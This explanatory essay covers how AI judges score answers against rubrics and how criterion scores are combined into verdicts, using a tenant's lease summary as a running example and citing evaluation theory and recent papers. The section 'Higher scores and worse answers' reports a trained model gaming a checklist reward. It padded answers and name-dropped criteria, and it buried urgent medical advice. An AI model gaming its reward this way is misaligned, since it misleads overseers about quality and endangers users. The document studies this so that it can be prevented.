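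The second test is weaker evidence than it looks. An answer that never mentions a drug's dose meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor "gives an incorrect dose", so a judge would be right to fail it on both. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but they used a 7-billion-parameter judge that is far less capable than current ones, and the results of Peng and colleagues make it unlikely that the best judges fail this badly. The method is still an easy precaution. A developer can write two lease summaries, one with the correct notice period and one with an incorrect period, and see whether the verdict changes.

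### Splitting one judgement into many

All these tests take the list of criteria for granted. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether splitting up a judgement makes the final score more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

- *Single rubric*: the judge reads the whole rubric, including a description of each score, and gives one overall score.
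- *Metaprompting*: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- *List of items*: the judge makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each item, and the system adds them up.
- *Criteria decomposition*: a model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- *Prompt optimisation*: software searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on synthetic examples.

The researchers compared the results with expert scores on student essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the scale, first for the single rubric and then for the split version, which is criteria decomposition in the first two columns and the list of items in the last two.

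| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 9.8 → 23.5 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 3.8 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 → 15.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 → 16.7 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 10.5 → 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 → 18.0 | 13.3 → 38.7 | 26.3 → 15.5 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

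Splitting increased the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons, although many of the differences are small. The other elaborate methods did no better overall. With a rewritten rubric, GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default.

This result counts against the assumption that more structure means more accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the checking step. In criteria decomposition, a model wrote the criteria and an algorithm fitted the weights to 85 synthetic examples, so the final score could be wrong even if every check was right. The biology test is a fairer comparison because its expert rubric already listed between 1 and 22 items per question. Splitting the rubric helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, but the test included only 48 answers. None of the judges was a reasoning model.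 The winning method also included written standards for every score, so its success doesn't support simply asking a judge which answer it prefers.

Developers who do want separate verdicts can ask for them all in one call or make a separate call for each. A single call is cheaper, but it risks a *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences every score, as seems to have happened with the annotators studied by Hosking and colleagues. Sunkavalli found that scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the effect. Peng and colleagues found that putting four or five criteria in one call made every judge they tested less accurate on coding transcripts, often by more than 10 points, but made little difference on research reports.

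### Errors that can be found

More checks also mean more chances to be wrong. A judge that is right on 95% of checks, with independent errors, would get all 11 criteria for a typical HealthBench conversation right only 57% of the time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a judge following a list of criteria also has a reason to ignore any fault that isn't on it.

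Checking each criterion separately lets a developer see where a judge fails. When Rao and Callison-Burch broke down their chatbot results, they found that Gemini 3 Flash caught 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A developer could replace the length check with a word count and keep the other checks. If the judge had given only an overall score, its tolerance of long answers would have been hard to separate from everything else it rewarded.

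Changes meant to correct a judge's errors also need testing, because they can introduce new ones. In another experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, on chemistry exams, adding five graded examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of 819 verdicts, the examples corrected 54 and made 32 others wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch could count both because they had a human label for every criterion.

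If a judge marks "gives the notice period correctly" as met for Answer A and quotes the sentence about one month, anyone with the lease can see the mistake. The developer can then test the judge on notice clauses in other leases.

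## Rules for combining criteria into one verdict

An AI judge that has scored two answers on several criteria still needs a rule for choosing between them. For example, it might score two summaries of a tenant's lease from 1 to 5 on four criteria, where the developer has decided that accuracy counts twice as much as any other criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
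| Accuracy | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coverage | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Tone | 0.2 | 5 | 3 |

The judge has marked summary A down for accuracy because it gives the wrong notice period. The synthesis rule now determines which summary the tenant gets.

### The weighted sum

The most familiar rule multiplies each score (s) by the weight of its criterion (w) and adds up the results:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

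A gets 0.8 for accuracy and 1.0 for each of the other three criteria, a total of 3.8. B gets 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6, or 3.6. A trails by 0.8 on accuracy but leads by 1.0 across the other three criteria combined, so it wins, and the tenant gets a pleasantly worded answer with the wrong notice period.

A compensatory rule lets strengths offset weaknesses, and sometimes people want that. Scriven mentions the decathlon, which gives ten events equal weight, and a barbecue contest in Kansas City where judges count appearance, tenderness and taste equally. But he considers the weighted sum invalid as a general way to measure merit, for several reasons.

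Weights are very hard to justify. A college appointing staff might decide that teaching matters more than research, but it would struggle to show that teaching matters twice as much rather than 50% more. In the lease example, summary B overtakes summary A only if accuracy counts more than 2.5 times as much as each of the other criteria. The verdict therefore depends on whether the right ratio is 2 or 3, which nothing in the two summaries can show. Scriven advises evaluators to keep weights equal unless they have overwhelming evidence against doing so, to try a ratio of 1.5 before 2, and almost never to go higher. A developer who followed that advice and used no other rule would always send the tenant summary A.

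A fixed weight also treats every point on a scale as equally valuable. Raising accuracy from 2 to 3 might mean correcting the notice period, while raising it from 4 to 5 might mean correcting the spelling of the landlord's name. If accuracy has three times the weight of each other criterion, B beats A, but correcting the landlord's name is worth as much as one point each on coverage, clarity and tone. Scriven suggests testing weights on invented cases like this one, and he expects large differences in weight to produce absurd results quickly.

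Davidson's objection is about how people behave. As MacDonald reports, she finds that numerical weights often leave an evaluation team with a conclusion that doesn't look right, so the team is tempted to adjust the weights until it does. A developer who sees A win and raises the weight of accuracy to 0.5 gets the right summary, but her overall impression of the two answers has then determined the weights. (Scriven's invented cases also involve adjusting weights to fit a judgement about which result is sensible. The difference is that an evaluator can do it before seeing the real candidates, when she has no favourite.)

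MacDonald also cites Shadish and colleagues, who worry about programs that help some groups and harm others. When scores are summed, a good total can hide the harm. For example, a chatbot's lease summaries could become clearer for most tenants and less accurate for those with unusual contracts, and its average score would still go up.

### Bars, hurdles and profiles

Scriven and Davidson's alternative, *qualitative weight and sum*, replaces the numbers with a few levels of importance. In a version from a talk they gave in 2000, quoted in BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative weight and sum*, each criterion has high, moderate or minor value, which limits the mark anything can earn on it. However good an answer is, it can earn at most a minor mark on a criterion of minor value.

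Suppose accuracy has high value, coverage and clarity have moderate value, and tone has minor value. A might earn a minor mark for accuracy, moderate marks for coverage and clarity, and a minor mark for tone. B earns a high mark for accuracy, a moderate mark for coverage, and minor marks for clarity and tone. After the evaluator cancels the marks they share, A has one moderate mark left and B has one high mark, so B is better. The evaluator doesn't have to decide how many moderate marks equal a high one. That would be necessary if A had three moderate marks left, so the method works best when the comparison isn't close.

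A bar deals with the notice period more directly. Scriven gives the example of a job that requires fluent Spanish. An applicant without it is rejected, whatever her other skills. A bar of 3 on accuracy eliminates A in the same way. Scriven suggests checking the criteria with bars first, since there is no point in assessing the rest of an application that has already failed. In his *Key Evaluation Checklist*, he has evaluators mark their values with both "stars", meaning weights, and bars.

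Scriven also describes a rare kind of high bar that guarantees acceptance to any candidate who clears it. He calls it the "Einstein bar", because a university considering an application from Einstein after 1905 could reasonably ignore how well he taught. It's hard to think of an equivalent for a lease summary.

Under Davidson's *soft hurdle*, a poor rating on one criterion limits the overall rating but, unlike a bar, doesn't eliminate the candidate. An overall hurdle (Davidson's "hard hurdle", and Scriven's "global" or "holistic" bar) is a pass mark for the combined result. Scriven's example is a doctoral applicant who barely meets every separate minimum and still isn't good enough to admit. An overall hurdle protects against general mediocrity, but not against one serious fault. Both lease summaries pass if the pass mark is 3.5, but only A passes if it is 3.7.

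The evaluator can also report a profile, which gives the result on each criterion separately and so needs no weights. MacDonald quotes Stake's complaint that a single grade such as A− misrepresents something complicated, while Scriven and Davidson think an evaluation that never combines its findings is usually unfinished. A profile is often enough for a developer who wants to know what to fix. But the chatbot has to send one summary or neither, and most training methods need a single number.

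| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.8 | 3.6 | A |
| Qualitative weight and sum | Two moderate, two minor | One high, one moderate, two minor | B |
| Weighted sum with a bar of 3 on accuracy | Fails | 3.6 | B |
| Soft hurdle: accuracy below 3 limits the total to 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | B |
| Overall hurdle of 3.5 | Passes | Passes | Both acceptable |
| Profile | 2, 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 3, 3 | No verdict |

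Bars don't remove the value judgement. A would pass a bar of 2 and win again, so the developer has to know what a 2 and a 3 mean, which is a question about standards. But it is an easier judgement to defend than a weight. "No summary with a wrong date is acceptable" is a sentence that a tenant or a lawyer can agree or disagree with, and few people have an opinion on whether accuracy deserves 0.4 or 0.5. (Whether evaluators should follow an explicit rule at all is a separate dispute.)

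### Weighted sums in AI training

AI developers have mostly chosen the rule that Scriven rejects. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out what has become the standard formula for training on a checklist:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here, s is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The formula sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights gives every prompt the same maximum reward, regardless of how long its checklist is.

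Suppose the lease checklist gives three points for the correct notice period and two each for explaining the deposit, repairs and renewal. A misses the first and meets the rest, so its reward is 6/9, or 0.67. If the developer adds a two-point penalty for misstating any term, the reward drops to 4/9, or 0.44. The policy can still earn the lost points back on other criteria. A also loses points twice for the same mistake, and Scriven warns that criteria in a list used for scoring shouldn't overlap.

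The best version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training with a judge that simply gave each answer an overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues also found that *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one score, did better on HealthBench than adding up separate verdicts.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Their method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), turns each instruction into a checklist, scores answers on every item and takes a weighted average of the scores. It improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks they used, raising its win rate on Arena-Hard by 3 points.

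*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that learns its weights from data. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings for an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then sets the weights based on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about explosives than in a request for a poem. This avoids using one fixed set of weights for every task. But the network learns from preference pairs, so its weights are no better justified than criteria extracted from preferences, and the final score is still a sum.

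Even a carefully chosen weight may not have the influence the developer intended. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the difference between the average score a judge gives to answers that meet it and to answers that don't. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to summaries with headings and 0.1 to those without, but is less able to tell whether a notice period is correct, and gives 0.6 to correct ones and 0.4 to wrong ones. The gains are 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, headings have four times as much influence on the total as the notice period. If the developer doubles the notice period's weight, headings still have twice as much.

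Rescaling each criterion so that all the gains are equal can make the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues tried this with the judge Mistral-7B, using correct labels that a developer normally wouldn't have, and the share of groups of answers that the system put in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that rescaling a criterion the judge can barely assess also magnifies the judge's errors on it.

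### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when a policy learns from a weighted sum, and whether a different rule would help. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with checklists from RubricHub, a public dataset, and scored its answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. *Coverage* is the usual HealthBench score, which uses the detailed criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* uses HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which were not used in training. These criteria are about whether the answer gets the main decision right, such as by clearly telling someone in an emergency to get help.

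After training on the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The usual score alone would have shown an improvement.

The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the original model. When a user typed "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that advice to seek care not be buried in text. In another answer, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. Two AI judges that compared pairs of answers without a checklist also preferred the original model, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

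The researchers attribute this to how much reward each criterion carries. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink fluids can add as much reward as a correct decision about whether a baby needs a hospital, and the reminder is far easier to produce. To check this, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, and merely rephrasing an answer changed it by about as much. A policy could therefore leave out the hospital decision, add a medical term and still increase its reward.

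They then trained the model again with the same criteria, word for word, under two other rules. The first, *conjunctive grouping*, puts related criteria in a group that earns its combined weight only if the answer meets all of them. The second, *implicit aggregation*, gives one score for the whole checklist. Their own method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out danger and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a single description and adds a *failure clause*, which names a fault that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

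| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
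| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The weighted sum lowered the model's appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 points, or about a third, and using a single overall score recovered 10.7, or 38%. Changing the weights recovered none, which fits Scriven's view that the problem is the weighted-sum method itself rather than any particular set of weights.

Grouping helps because it ties the benefit of improving on one criterion to the policy's chances of meeting the others in the group. If these chances are independent, the benefit is proportional to their product. In a group of three where the policy meets two criteria 20% and 50% of the time, improving on the third earns 10% of what it would earn if the other two were always met. If the policy meets each of those two 90% of the time, the figure is 81%. The policy therefore gains little from meeting easy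 criteria in a group it otherwise fails.

ProRubric still scored 17.3 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that leave out most of what the detailed criteria require. They also find that ProRubric only slows the decline, because the reward still adds up the groups' scores, so the policy can increase its reward by adding material that satisfies another group. Its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The two AI judges that compared answers without a checklist disagreed about whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's.

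Training the same model to copy the example answers that come with RubricHub worked better on this test than any of the rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and also raised the HealthBench score. Performance fell elsewhere, and the larger 8-billion-parameter version lost 12 points on a difficult science test. But the result shows that the medical examples didn't cause the collapse.

Length is harder to rule out than *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests. The "shorter" version cut answers by 42%, which probably still left them more than twice as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric also produced very long answers but scored well above the weighted sum, which is a better reason to doubt that length explains everything. Both scores come from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not from doctors.

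The evidence against adding up scores on separate criteria is stronger than the evidence for bars (minimum requirements). In medicine, a judge that read the whole list and gave a single score did as well as ProRubric, and giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The researchers therefore don't claim that strictly requiring every criterion to be met is the better rule.

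With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. (The medical figure differs slightly from the one above because it comes from a different set of prompts.) The researchers can't explain the gain in writing, though they suggest that a policy may work extra material into the piece instead of just adding it at the end. In science, simply regrouping the criteria or scoring them together recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups.

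### Gates for essential criteria

ProRubric makes every group of criteria all-or-nothing. A developer could instead reserve that treatment for the few criteria that matter most, as Scriven does with bars. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which trains a model to answer questions about images. Each criterion is either "essential" or "additional", and the reward is a weighted sum multiplied by a gate:

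reward = gate × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

The gate is 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion (scores below 0.5 out of 1) or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is 1. If the correct notice period is essential and clear headings are additional, A's reward is 0 no matter how good its headings are. The rule about partly met criteria works a little like an overall hurdle, since an answer can fail without having any single serious fault.

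Models trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models trained only on whether the final answer was right. But Yu and colleagues also changed several other things, including how they checked each criterion, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

### Dependencies among criteria

Some criteria matter only in combination with others. A lease summary might earn a point for working out the last day on which the tenant can give notice. If the summary has the notice period wrong, that date will be wrong or right only by accident, but a judge who only checks whether the summary gives a date may still award the point. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this *false credit propagation* in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. Judging each criterion separately can also produce unfair penalties, such as when a checklist deducts points for a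 missing medical warning from an answer that gives no medical advice.

Their method, GEAR, first has a model draw a graph of which criteria depend on which. It then reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer probably fails the one it depends on. For a criterion with one such prerequisite, the calculation is:

adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion, which GEAR treats as a probability, and q is the probability that the answer meets the prerequisite. The *retention factor*, λ, is the share of the credit the answer keeps if it fails the prerequisite. Lv and colleagues set it at 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies. A criterion with several prerequisites has one bracket for each, and the brackets are multiplied together.

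Suppose the judge scores the deadline in the lease summary at 0.9 but gives the notice period only a 10% chance of being right. If the notice period is a strong prerequisite for the deadline, the deadline's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A plain weighted sum would use 0.9, and a strict gate would give 0. GEAR then puts the adjusted scores into the usual weighted sum.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule, using the same criteria and judge, and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. The table shows the average score across the three types of task.

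| Model | Weighted sum | Strict gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

GEAR was better than the weighted sum on every benchmark. On the medical test, a random graph with the same number of connections did slightly worse than no graph, so the gain comes from identifying the right dependencies. In blind comparisons, people preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 73% of the cases where they had a preference.

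A simpler remedy, which needs no graph, achieved about half of this gain. When Lv and colleagues wrote the condition into the dependent criterion and kept the weighted sum, the average for the two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. In the lease checklist, that would mean changing "gives the last day for notice" to "gives the last day for notice, based on the correct notice period".

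GEAR has limits as a substitute for bars. It reduces credit only for criteria that depend on the failed one, so A would keep all its points for tone and layout. GEAR's main results also use the same kind of checklist scores that rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while the answers got worse. The human comparison makes it less likely that the same thing happened with GEAR, but the judges assessed how well answers seemed to fit the criteria, and Lv and colleagues say this did not test expert factual correctness.

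### What bars cost

The strict gates in that experiment did worse than the weighted sum, which is the best evidence here against adding bars everywhere. Lv and colleagues suggest that strict gates discard valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. When people had confirmed that an answer met both a criterion and its prerequisite, the strict version kept only 23% of the credit the answer deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR.

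A judging error affects the score much more when the criterion is a bar than when it is one term in a sum. Suppose a lease checklist has four essential criteria, and the judge is right on 95% of checks, with independent errors. A perfect summary then has an 81% chance of passing all four, so nearly one in five perfect summaries scores zero. If the developer added up the four criteria with equal weights instead, one mistake would lower a perfect summary's score by a quarter. The risk grows with each bar, which is a good reason to have few of them.

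It is also a reason to use the most reliable checks for criteria that have bars. Yu and colleagues have a language model extract a value from the answer without showing it the correct value, and an ordinary program then compares the two. For the lease, the model would extract "one month" from Answer A, and the program would compare it with the two months that someone has already confirmed from the contract. A developer who couldn't check every criterion this carefully might still be able to check the notice period this way.

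Bars also produce ties, because every answer that fails gets the same score, whether it has one wrong date or invents half the lease. When ProRubric put all the criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the groups of answers sampled in training had the same reward for every answer, so GRPO had nothing to learn from those groups. Appropriateness, at 36.9, was no worse than with several groups of criteria, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

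Reducing each criterion to a yes or a no has a similar effect even without bars. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, adding up the judge's degrees of confidence put 75.3% of groups in exactly the right order, while counting yes-or-no verdicts did so for 31.4%, largely because counting produces so many ties. The experiment defined the right order by how many criteria each answer really meets, so it shows that yes-or-no scores lose information, but it can't show that an answer meeting more criteria is better.

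Evaluators face the same problem in practice. BetterEvaluation quotes Scriven and Davidson's warning that organisations often set a bar for a job, find that no applicant clears it, and have to lower it. Early in training, a policy may also produce nothing that clears the bar. If all eight of its draft summaries get the notice period wrong, a strict bar gives every draft 0, and the scores don't show which draft was closest.

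A developer could avoid the ties by ranking every answer that clears the bar above every answer that doesn't, and using the weighted sum to order the answers within each set. With scores from 1 to 5, the developer could do this by subtracting 5 from the total of any answer that fails. B keeps its 3.6, and A drops to −1.2 but stays above a summary that is equally wrong but worse written. This seems sensible for choosing among drafts, provided the chatbot can still decline to send any that fail. But in training, when all eight drafts give the wrong notice period, the policy learns to write more like the most polished of them, whereas it would learn nothing from them under a strict bar.

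## The case for holistic judgement

Weighted sums, bars and hurdles all turn separate scores into a verdict by rule. Some respected evaluators think good judgement doesn't work by rule, and some of the AI evidence supports them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, giving one score for a whole checklist did better on HealthBench than adding up separate verdicts on its items, and in medicine a single score did as well as ProRubric's grouped criteria.

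### Scriven and Stake

In "The Final Synthesis" (1994), Scriven complained that many evaluators collect evidence carefully and then jump to a verdict. MacDonald quotes him calling this unexplained step "the Achilles heel of the whole effort", because it is only the evaluator's reaction to everything that came before. Two evaluators could react differently to the same evidence, and a reader could not tell which to trust.

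Three years later, Robert Stake and eleven of his graduate students objected in *The evolving syntheses of program value* (Stake, Migotsky et al., 1997) that valuing is already part of perception. An evaluator who visits a classroom sees a lively lesson or a dull one and refines that impression as she sees more, rather than recording neutral facts and valuing them afterwards. They consider this a more basic logic than applying criteria and standards.

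They also doubt that rules reduce bias, because bias can get into the statements of need, the standards and the weights that the rules require. In the lease example, a developer who likes polished writing can weight accuracy at 0.4 instead of 0.5, and an explicit rule will then pick Answer A, the summary with the wrong notice period.

Scriven has a good answer to the point about bias, which is that a critic can find and dispute the 0.4 but can't do the same with a bias in someone's overall impression. The point about perception is harder to answer. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off before anyone had a criterion that would catch the problem. The dietitians in the study by Szymanski and colleagues thought of some criteria only after an answer had alarmed them.

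Stake and his students applaud Scriven's wish for more careful reasoning, and they ask for "disciplined intuition" rather than snap verdicts. The discipline comes from harsh criticism of the evaluator's interpretation as it develops, and from looking at the program through competing frames, such as its goals, its disputed issues or even Scriven's own rules, without settling permanently on any of them.

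MacDonald describes a procedure by Eoyang and Oakden that suggests what this could involve. The evaluator asks what the data show in general, then looks for exceptions, contradictions and surprises, and finally for anything still puzzling. For Answer A, the first question might produce "a clear and complete summary", and the search for exceptions might turn up the notice period. An AI judge that writes two sentences of explanation and picks A has skipped these steps.

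Stake and his colleague Schwandt recommend the approach only when the evaluation team can grasp the whole of what it is evaluating, both intellectually and practically. A lease summary easily meets that condition, but a chatbot with millions of users doesn't, because nobody can read more than a small fraction of what it writes.

### Argument, and refusing a single verdict

Ernest House takes a position between the two. In *Integrating the Quantitative and Qualitative*, House (1994) accepts Scriven's basic logic but treats an evaluation as an argument addressed to an audience, with criteria that evaluators often, though not always, spell out. He imagines a reading program whose students do no better on a standardised test but show deeper understanding in interviews. House would have the evaluator find out why the two results differ instead of averaging them with a formula. The test may not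 have measured deeper understanding, or the interviewers may have asked leading questions. The overall conclusion depends on the explanation.

In later work with Kenneth Howe, House adds deliberation among the people a program affects. The evaluator is still responsible for the conclusion, because powerful groups can distort the discussion. MacDonald notes that House's stages correspond to Fournier's four steps, plus some "intuitive to-and-fro reasoning".

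Other evaluators would rather not give an overall verdict. Lee Cronbach worried about oversimplification and suggested reporting individual findings. Marvin Alkin prefers to present the facts and let stakeholders judge their value. Abma and Mabry, who write from a postmodern position, reject synthesis. Abma favours reports that present conflicting readings without resolving them.

A single verdict suits a tenant who wants to know his notice period, but it can leave out a reasonable minority view. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a study of Thai bar-exam answers in which three examiners disagreed because the grading regulation didn't cover a point. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that matched the majority's reading or came close to it, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. A developer who saw only the AI scores wouldn't know that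 the examiners had disagreed.

### What evaluators do in practice

Evaluators themselves often leave out the step that Scriven cares about most. Nunns and colleagues' New Zealand survey, described earlier, found that nearly half of the reports that reached conclusions didn't base them on stated criteria or comparators. In Hurteau and colleagues' Canadian survey, no report explained its synthesis. Davidson read half a dozen other reports and found "free associations" between the evaluation questions and whatever data seemed relevant.

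Scriven's supporters see bad practice in these findings. Stake's sympathizers could reply that experienced professionals apparently reach verdicts without a formula. The surveys can't settle this because they recorded how authors justified their conclusions, not whether the conclusions were right. MacDonald found very little empirical research on how evaluators reach overall conclusions, so the profession has no good evidence that its recommended method produces better verdicts than disciplined intuition does. Research on schools and on psychologists comes closer to testing whether it does.

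### Comparative judgement in schools

In comparative judgement, an assessor reads two pieces of work and chooses the better one, without a rubric. Many assessors do this for many pairs. A statistical model, often the Bradley-Terry model (*Pair2Score*, 2026), then turns their choices into a score for each piece. Most reward models use the same formula. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they put a value on one.

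No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, now uses AI judges as well as teachers. Christodoulou and Wheadon report in *The black box of AI assessment* that two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and that the AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. The AI judges agree with one another more than people do. The scores they give also rise with pupils' age as earlier research would predict, quickly at first and then more slowly.

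Christodoulou reads the largest disagreements between people and AI after each assessment. She says most of them come from a teacher pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. The company recommends 90% AI judgements and 10% human ones, so that people still see every piece of writing twice. The company is describing its own product, but it acknowledges that its AI judges struggle with unusual responses and that it has yet to test them thoroughly against deliberate attempts to fool them.

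The main criticism of comparative judgement is that agreement shows only that judges respond to the same thing, which might be the wrong thing. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves point out that an AI measuring only essay length would be extremely reliable, but teachers would eventually teach pupils to be long-winded. Comparative judgement also produces a score without explaining it, so a pupil can't learn from it what to improve, and a developer can't learn which part of a lease summary to fix.

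### Lawyers with and without a rubric

The strongest evidence for holistic comparison of AI outputs comes from law. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 realistic tasks from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, such as rewriting an indemnity clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of each document, with prompts meant to produce three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then either scored a document against a detailed checklist or chose the better of two. The study collected about 1,500 judgements of each type, or roughly 51 per task.

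The lawyers' choices put the three versions in almost exactly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.150 for the checklist scores. Choosing also took less than half as long, and AI graders showed the same pattern. The gap was much smaller for individual judgements, at 0.669 against 0.542, so much of the advantage of comparison came from pooling many choices.

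This is a remarkable result for checklists that legal experts wrote and other legal experts reviewed. But "quality" here means whatever the prompts changed. It is reassuring that a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. If the differences were mainly in depth or polish, though, a reader comparing two documents would notice them at once, while a checklist of required content might not record them. The checklists also combined points into a weighted total, so the result may be evidence against that scoring method as much as against explicit criteria. And ranking the three versions correctly wouldn't reveal a legal error that all of them contained.

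Other comparisons are less favourable. On US law exams, *SoK* reports, an AI judge that compared answers with the rubric in front of it only matched one that scored each answer against the rubric. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of comparing papers disappeared after recalibration. Scoring papers one at a time had ordered them about as well, but had put the scores in the wrong places on the scale. That can't explain the lawyers' results, which depend only on order, but it may explain some of the reported successes of comparison. (Pairwise AI judges can also be more reliable than pointwise ones, as Anand found, without being more accurate.)

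When AI judges score answers one at a time, neither overall marks nor marks on separate criteria consistently agree better with people's marks. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured how often AI judges and people put essays in the same order, using a statistic that equals 1 when they always do. On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.437 for overall marks and 0.362–0.497 for five separate traits. With examples and more context, its agreement on the traits rose to 0.472–0.554. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement was 0.576 for overall marks and never exceeded 0.559 for a trait.

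On a test of how well answers follow instructions, the overall mark scored much higher with GPT-4o than yes-or-no questions did (0.536 against 0.167), though such figures depend partly on how researchers combine the yes-or-no answers. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that the better approach varied by dataset.

### Formulas against experts

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied the closely related question of whether experts or formulas predict better. MacDonald cites the evaluator William Mehrens, who in 1990 distinguished *statistical* synthesis, which combines data by calculation, from *clinical* synthesis, which means "eyeballing" the data to reach a decision. The terms come from research on diagnosis and prediction. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions, such as which prisoners would reoffend,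 with those of simple formulas. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues found that across 136 studies, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly better in only a small minority.

Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that even adding up the relevant factors with equal weights often beats expert judgement. This fits Scriven's advice to keep weights equal, but is hard to reconcile with his view that weighted sums are invalid.

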